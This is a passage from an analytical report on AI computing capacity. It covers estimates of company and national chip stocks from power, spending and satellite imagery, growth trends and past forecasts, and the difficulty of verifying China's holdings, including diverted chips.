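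Cheaper chips could account for the rest if Anthropic pays about a fifth less per gigawatt than OpenAI. It may pay less because it relies heavily on Trainium and TPUs, while OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia GPUs. The two companies may also count costs or power differently, or OpenAI's estimate may be wrong.

Epoch AI uses the memo's figure but allows a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW of IT power. It assumes that Trainium2 chips use about half of this power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs use the rest, at about 977. This gives a median of 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI, a lower ratio than for power, because Trainium2 does less work per watt than Blackwell. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

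A simple comparison of annual spending implies that Anthropic had 42% as much compute as OpenAI, or about 690,000 H100e based on the estimate of OpenAI's fleet from its cloud bill. Amazon's sites are a partial check on that figure. The Indiana campus provided about 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, provided about 200,000. That would leave almost nothing for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere, so the spending comparison must understate its compute.

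The Indiana figure is uncertain. Amazon confirmed nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips there in October 2025 and planned a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimate of 700,000 for December lies between the two. The site also isn't an independent test of the 1.19 million figure, because Epoch AI used it to set Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power. Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives no gigawatt figures and doesn't break down the chips by type, so it didn't resolve the uncertainty.

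Growth rates are even less reliable. Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so it estimated from spending and got 209,000 H100e. The increase to 1.19 million a year later is 5.7-fold, while reported spending rose 2.7-fold. Some of the apparent growth may come from the change in method.

### Reading a data centre from above

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and at most large AI sites the equipment that removes it stands outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres uses high-resolution satellite images to count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

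IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips this power can support depends on their type. If the owner hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company was buying about three months earlier.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

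Most sites don't fit so closely. Depending on how an operator runs its equipment, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had used some of the same data to adjust the model. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site's computing power, it generally allows a factor of 1.5 because the type of chip is also uncertain.

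Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Permits and company statements help catch such errors. American data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, which list the number of generators and their power. But at some large sites the generators can supply much less power than the site uses, and plans can change after a permit is filed. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

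Few outsiders can repeat this work in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately and Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images matter most where companies disclose little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. Two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI chips. Epoch AI dated each building's opening largely from satellite images of its fans, which leave coloured smears if they are spinning when the picture is taken.

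| Date | Newly operating building | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Epoch AI didn't count Building 4 in March 2026 because no water vapour was visible above its cooling towers and a crane still stood over the building. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

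The images can't show how full the buildings are. Epoch AI assumes 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger New Area rather than for Huawei's buildings. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI also infers the type of chip, a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, whose 8-bit speeds are uncertain. Applying Epoch AI's usual uncertainty factor of 1.5 in each direction would give a range of 54,000 to about 120,000 H100e.

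### How much of the world's stock do site surveys cover?

Adding up known sites gives a much lower total than adding up chip sales. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and estimated that their dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

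The dataset's coverage was uneven. It included 20% to 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. Nvidia's customers often publicise their new systems, and Nvidia gains from the attention. Google has less reason to advertise chips that it keeps in its own buildings. Chinese companies may also stay quiet about their chips to avoid American scrutiny.

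Gaps like these can distort comparisons between countries. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues think the dataset covered a similar share of each country's capacity, at 10% to 20%, but coverage could still differ twofold within that range. If the dataset covered 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese and 15% of everyone else's, the true American share would be about 63% and the Chinese share about 25%.

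On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its current data-centre directory included 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The directory focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. It omits many sites under 100 MW, which together could make up a significant share of the total.

### Which errors cancel out?

Some mistakes don't affect the world total. If Epoch AI assigns too many of Nvidia's chips to Microsoft, it assigns too few to someone else. Errors at individual sites also tend to cancel when the sites are added together. If 25 equally large sites each had an independent error of up to a factor of 1.5, their combined total would probably be within about 8% of the truth.

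But many of the errors aren't independent. Epoch AI uses the same figure for the power drawn by networks and other supporting equipment in its estimates for OpenAI and for individual sites. If that figure is too low, all of those chip counts are too high. An error in the estimate of Nvidia's prices changes the estimated number of chips at every company that buys from it, but hardly affects how the companies rank. For this reason, Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more chips.

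The methods also depend on many of the same analysts. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis for Nvidia's prices, Huawei's production, Amazon's use of Trainium and the division of chips within Meta. It sees only the research that such firms make public. If SemiAnalysis is wrong, several of Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong while still agreeing with one another.

Comparing Epoch AI's databases with each other isn't always an independent test either. Its figure for the chips xAI owns comes from its study of xAI's data centres, so the two will match. The directory's 46% coverage depends on the sales estimates, and if those were 10% too low, the true coverage would be about 41%. The two estimates of OpenAI's fleet are a better test because one starts from electricity and the other from money, although both starting figures probably came from OpenAI.

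## How fast is the hardware growing, and how have forecasts of it fared?

Chip designers now sell about two and a half times as much computing capacity each quarter as they did a year earlier. The largest data centre has grown faster, and the compute used to train the largest language models has grown faster still.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
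| Capacity sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 | not given | 9 months |
| Largest single site | 3.3-fold | August 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.3 to 5.1 (simulated) | 7 months |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | since 2020 | 4 to 6 (90% interval) | 5 months |

Sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose from about 90,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later. In the last quarter of 2025, all designers together sold about 4 million H100e. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, because Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July 2026.

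Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 measures total available capacity, not quarterly sales, and covers a period that includes the 2023 surge. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

### Why training compute can outgrow chip sales

A developer can increase the compute of its largest training run faster than the world's chip supply grows by training for longer, using a larger share of the chips, or getting more work out of each one.

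Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute requires the computing speed behind the largest run to grow only 3.6-fold a year. That is close to the growth of the largest site. The leading developers' rising share of computing capacity explains much of the remaining gap. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's tripled each year, so OpenAI's share rose by a third annually. Better use of chips can account for the rest, although a gain such as the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic happens only once.

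This breakdown is rough because the periods differ, and the fivefold trend may no longer hold. If the trend had continued since Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, the largest run by December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. A run of that size would take more than four months on all of the chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2, the data centre with the most computing power, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. SpaceX rents out part of the site, so such a run probably hasn't happened there.

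### The record for the largest site

Since 2024 the record has passed between five companies.

| Date | Site | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceX) | 100,000 | estimated |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | estimated |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | estimated |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | estimated |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | estimated |
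| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | estimated |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | estimated |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,112,000 | estimated |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | projected |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | projected |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | projected |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | projected |

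Epoch AI thinks its estimates for the record holders are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and it fitted the growth rate to only about ten of these estimates. The figures for Colossus 2 are more reliable than most. SpaceX disclosed 110,000 GB200 GPUs, 110,000 GB300s and a further expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* finds enough cooling and gas turbines for all of these GPUs by mid-June 2026.

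Which site is largest depends on whether size is measured by power or compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Colossus 2 has more compute, because New Carlisle's Trainium chips do less computing per watt. In September, Epoch AI's general overview still listed New Carlisle's roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents as the record for computing power, but Epoch AI's own data had put Colossus 2 above that figure.

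When Colossus 1 opened, it had about 2% of all the capacity sold up to then. Colossus 2 had about 3.6% in June 2026. Most of the largest site's growth has therefore come from the growth of the whole industry.

The projections imply slower growth. The largest site would grow from 1.1 million H100e in June 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold so far. If the earlier trend continued, it would have about 5.3 million H100e by January 2028. Epoch AI describes the late-2027 sites as a return to trend, but they would be near the bottom of its 90% prediction interval. Delays would slow growth further, and Epoch AI considers them more likely than early completion.

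Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could raise the record again in the second quarter of 2028, when Epoch AI projects it will reach 2,263 MW. If all its chips matched Hyperion's computing per megawatt, the site would have about 5 million H100e. Even then, the record would have grown only about 2.2-fold a year since June 2026.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have used different units, so we converted their figures to H100e or FLOP where necessary before scoring them in the table below. If a forecast gave only a growth rate or a target for a date beyond the available data, we used its stated trend to calculate a value for a date the data cover.

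| Forecast | Quantity and date | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | 1.1 million H100e, 0.95 GW of IT power |
| Epoch AI's scaling study (August 2024) | Largest run, July 2025 | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's scaling study | Largest run, December 2026 | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP | unknown; highest guess 10^27 |
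| Supercomputer study (April 2025) | Largest system, June 2026 | 630,000 H100e | 1.1 million H100e |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | World total, mid-2026 | 28 million H100e | 31 million H100e |
| *AI 2027* | Leading developer, end of 2025 | 2.5 million H100e, 2 GW | 1.7 million H100e, 1.9 GW |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years. His round-number forecasts were 100,000 H100e in 2024, a million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. The 2024 figure was hardly a forecast, since xAI was already building Colossus 1, but the 2026 one was very accurate. Aschenbrenner was also right that the 2026 cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars; Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. The 2028 forecast of 10 million H100e and 10 GW looks too high for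 a single site, since the largest sites now planned for that year have about half the chips and a quarter of the power. Several linked sites could still reach it.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 almost exactly matches the compute used to train Grok 4. No known run since Grok 4 has kept up with that rate, but the 2030 figure is still within reach, because threefold annual growth from Grok 4 would be enough to reach it by the end of 2030.

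Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputer had doubled every nine months since 2019. If their trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have 2 million chips, hardware costing $200 billion and a power requirement of 9 GW. It would have far fewer chips than Aschenbrenner's numbers, but the projection assumes much faster ones. Its speed of 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second equals that of about 20 million H100s. That is close to the 22 million H100s that could complete Sevilla and colleagues' largest run, of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, in 8.6 months.

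The supercomputer projection has been too low so far. The largest site had 1.8 times as much compute in June 2026 as the trend implied, although a site isn't necessarily one connected system. If sites keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the first with 20 million H100 equivalents will open in late 2028. At the slower pace of known construction plans, it will open in early 2030, about when the paper projected.

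A forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had the world's AI compute growing from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Actual compute is slightly ahead of that path and needs to grow only 2.2-fold a year to reach 100 million on time. The scenario overestimated by more than 40% the compute that the leading developer would have at the end of 2025, but it was almost exactly right about power, because OpenAI was still running many older chips, which do less computing per watt.

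In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group behind AI 2027 assessed its own forecasts and judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the largest training run as a possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. The scenario's fictional leading company had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and perhaps 16 times Epoch's guess for GPT-4.5.

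Forecasts of hardware have done better than forecasts of training runs. Hardware plans are visible a year or two ahead, and companies usually finish the sites they have paid for. The size of a run depends on how a developer divides its chips, and outsiders can seldom check the result. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years. Among the known sites, only QTS Cedar Rapids would be large enough by then.

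### What could limit growth

Memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimated the quarterly world supply of processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, then compared each with the amount that AI chips used, allowing for the time between making a component and shipping the finished chip.

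AI companies could therefore get more chips by taking over advanced wafer capacity that had served other products. Once AI chips use most of that capacity, their number can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. AI accounted for only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, according to an estimate in a reply to a 2025 essay on LessWrong, an online forum. According to a forecast in another reply, the factory limit will start to matter around 2028.

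Electricity limits a single site more than it limits the industry, because a developer can spread its chips over several sites. SpaceX got power for Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A 9 GW site would need about four times as much power as the largest one planned for 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) models future training runs. Epoch lowered the investment figures in two of its scenarios because the first versions implied an unreasonable total demand for power in 2030.

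In the revised scenarios, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030 in the median case, $30 billion in the conservative and $1 trillion in the aggressive. These figures cover only servers and networks, which make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost. On that basis, Colossus 2 cost roughly $25 billion in June 2026 and will pass $30 billion with its next expansion. The conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after disappointing progress, already looks too low. In the median scenario, the cost grows by 60% to 70% a year from now on, about as fast as the hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending.

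Whether they can keep doing so is unclear. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030.

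Training runs will also stop getting longer once they reach their economic limit of about nine months, probably around 2027. After that, a developer that wants fivefold growth in training compute will have to increase the computing speed used for its largest run fivefold instead of 3.6-fold.

### Better algorithms and the demand for chips

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. The estimated saving is threefold a year, though Epoch AI gives a range of twofold to sixfold. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. If the trend holds, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with about 53,000 H100s, and two years later with about 18,000, or 7,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI's range implies 4,500 to 40,000 H100s after two years.

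Developers have used these savings to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips. If next year's largest training run had five times the compute of this year's and used methods three times as efficient, it would achieve as much as a run with 15 times the compute using this year's methods. More people also use a given level of ability as it gets cheaper, and token demand has been growing about tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

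Finding better methods also takes chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas. In a reply to the LessWrong essay, one commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. If so, a chip shortage would eventually slow progress from better methods as well as from more compute.

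### Will growth slow before 2030?

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) makes the best-known case for a sharp slowdown. Nesov calculated that the computing speed of the largest training system was growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while its cost grew 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure borderline plausible and the second out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, growth would come only from more computing speed per dollar and would drop to about 1.4-fold a year. Computing speed would increase 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

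Nesov's figure for 2026, about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, matches Colossus 2. The figure for 2028, about 15 million, is roughly three times what the largest planned site could hold in mid-2028. Growth at single sites may therefore slow earlier than the essay predicts, unless developers link several sites.

The replies mostly dispute how severe the slowdown will be. One commenter split the growth into better chips (1.35-fold a year), more chips (1.65-fold) and a larger share for the biggest run (1.5-fold). The share cannot grow forever, but the commenter expected the other two to keep growing, at 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold a year, for a combined 1.56-fold. The largest system would then double in speed about every 19 months, compared with 25 months on Nesov's figure. Others expected Nvidia to lose its high profit margins, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov answered that removing all the avoidable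 margin would save less than three of the 22 years.

Newer data support a somewhat milder slowdown. Epoch AI found that computing speed per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years. The world's stock of chips would also keep growing quickly at first, even if annual sales stopped rising. Designers sold about 19 million H100e in the year to mid-2026, and selling the same amount over the next year would increase the stock by 60%.

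Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios are more optimistic about when growth will slow. In the median case, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030 because AI companies' revenue rises fast enough to pay for it. Power and chip supply slow investment only after that. By May 2026, Epoch AI was more cautious. It expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep increasing their compute about fourfold a year by taking chips from other users, but thought this could last only a few years. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute to slow.

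The main disagreement is about revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing at its current rate for another year, each company will be paying about $150 billion a year in 2027. A $140 billion system in 2028 would then be affordable, and money might not be the first limit. If the two companies' revenue falters, lenders and hyperscalers have little reason to keep raising their own spending.

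Even with plenty of money, training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year until 2030. Once training runs stop getting longer, compute would grow 3.3-fold a year if total capacity grew 2.5-fold and the leading developers' share of it rose by a third. When their share can't rise any further, growth would fall to 2.5-fold. To keep growing fivefold, they would need chip production to grow twice as fast as it does now, and there is no sign of that in the latest sales figures.

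## Why is it hard to verify who holds how much compute?

Sales figures show roughly how many AI chips exist, but not where they are or who is using them. Among large national stocks, China's is the hardest to verify, because American export rules give buyers there a reason to hide their best chips. One of the most detailed estimates puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

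### Resales and storage

A server containing Nvidia's chips may pass from its maker through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had reached China illegally, and said they came from "our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

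Tracing even one rack through its chain of sales can take a lot of work. In November 2026, Bloomberg found an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack listed as collateral for a loan to a company at a Shanghai data centre. Shipping such a rack to China requires an American licence. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reporters looked up its serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made it. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. A few days later it said that it had legally delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai is still unknown. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose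 its Malaysian buyers, so the government presumably has no complete list.

Chips in storage are harder still to count because they draw no power and give off no heat, so estimates based on electricity use or satellite images miss them. In October 2026 the Chinese reseller Runli Tech advertised 80 servers with 640 Nvidia B300 GPUs, equivalent to about 1,500 H100s, which it said were in Malaysia. The research firm WireScreen found the advertisements but couldn't confirm that any of Runli's shipments had contained restricted Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026). Advertisements are weak evidence because two sellers can offer the same servers, or a seller can offer servers it doesn't have.

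### Owners, tenants and commercial secrecy

An inspector who found every chip and identified its owner would still not know who was using it. A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia without importing any. In April 2026 Epoch AI said such rentals were generally legal under American export rules, provided the customer and its purpose passed certain checks. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

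Cloud companies know who pays them, but they have commercial reasons not to disclose this. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would give a figure. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that the providers don't appear to share the number with the American government either, if they track it at all.

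Even the owner's identity can be unclear. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. A database that listed Megaspeed's chips as Singaporean because the company is registered there could be wrong about who controls it.

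### Chips that no foreign company sells

Outsiders can estimate China's purchases of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's accounts. They have no comparable source for most chips that Chinese companies design, and forecasts differ widely. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats production of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000.

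Some smaller Chinese chipmakers plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses may improve the estimates. Few Chinese data centres have had a satellite study like Epoch AI's of Huawei's Horinger campus. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters. Because the Chinese figures cover only verified systems, the staff treated them as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

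### China's total stock

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of compute. All the figures are inferred, though the figure for legal imports is based largely on public companies' accounts.

| Source of compute | H100e (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
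| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Measured in H100e, nearly half of the legal imports are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American export rules of October 2023. China bought about 1.5 million of them before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow. But they have high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal imports would come to 1.7 million H100e.

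The total also leaves out pending orders for Nvidia's H200. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China, mostly H200s. Exports on that scale would more than triple the computing power that China has legally imported, measured in H100 equivalents.

Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic compute, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. The rest comes from at least nine other companies. The largest is Alibaba's chip unit, with 470,000 chips (about 70,000 H100e). ChinaTalk rates these figures as more reliable than those for diverted or rented chips, but they are based on the chips' rated speeds, which few outsiders have tested.

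Rented capacity is the largest item and the least certain. ChinaTalk assigned ranges to the clusters it knew about, mostly in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for the others. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter, which seems right because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, so distance from the developer's office hardly slows them. A better reason for doubt is that the rented chips are spread over many sites.

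The published range for the total is almost exactly the sum of the four lower limits (1.75 million) to the sum of the four upper limits (4.8 million). The total would be that far off only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million. Diverted and rented chips account for about three quarters of the spread, so better data on domestic chips would narrow it only a little.

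ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate, by another writer, of how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. It too came to about 2.8 million H100e. The writers compared results only after finishing, so the match is encouraging, but both estimates have such wide ranges that it could easily be luck.

According to a reader's comment on the article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. The comment doesn't give the precision of those operations. The figure equals 1.6 million H100s if they are 16-bit, which is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips, but only 800,000 if they are 8-bit. An official count might also leave out diverted chips.

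China's share of the world's compute depends on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's ownership data, while ChinaTalk's total is 14% of the chips sold worldwide by then. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share at about 10% of all AI compute since 2022, based on customs records and domestic production. Much of the difference between 5% and 10% may be diverted chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3% of the world's stock. Most of the remaining difference from ChinaTalk's 14% is capacity rented from American and other foreign companies.

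### How many chips have smugglers diverted to China?

Three groups have published statistical estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first, and each later estimate drew on it. Epoch AI reran the other models' code to compare them.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
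| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) used reports by six news outlets and its own search of Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS then simulated trade in small orders through resellers and in large orders by cloud companies.

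ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. During that work, US prosecutors charged several people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. That one case raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from indictments and news reports, ranging from a student with six chips to the Supermicro case with about 80,000. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The model reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected cases.

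The estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that investigators find. Epoch AI's median is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another. If 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's result from this method is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

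The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Typical values within those ranges, 75 sellers and about 1,560 chips each, give roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of diverted chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 144,000. A few very large sellers could push it much higher. For both years together, the full model gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

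Epoch AI then averages the two results, giving more weight to the first, and gets 660,000. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million may be too narrow. Its lower limit is higher than that of either method alone, which makes sense only if the two methods' errors are largely independent. But both methods rely on some of the same news reports, and Epoch AI thinks some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

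Tavenner attributes CSET's figure of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 only to "one estimate", most likely Epoch AI's 466,000 chips, so it is not a fourth estimate. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is a less likely source, even though it is closer to 450,000, because it is in H100 equivalents and corresponds to only 378,000 chips.

Using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the estimate of China's total stock from 2.8 million to about 3 million H100e. It is also unclear how useful the diverted chips are, because Nvidia doesn't service them and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

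### The gap in the trade data

Customs records can provide evidence of diversion even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with large-scale diversion. At the average price per chip in its figures for the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e.

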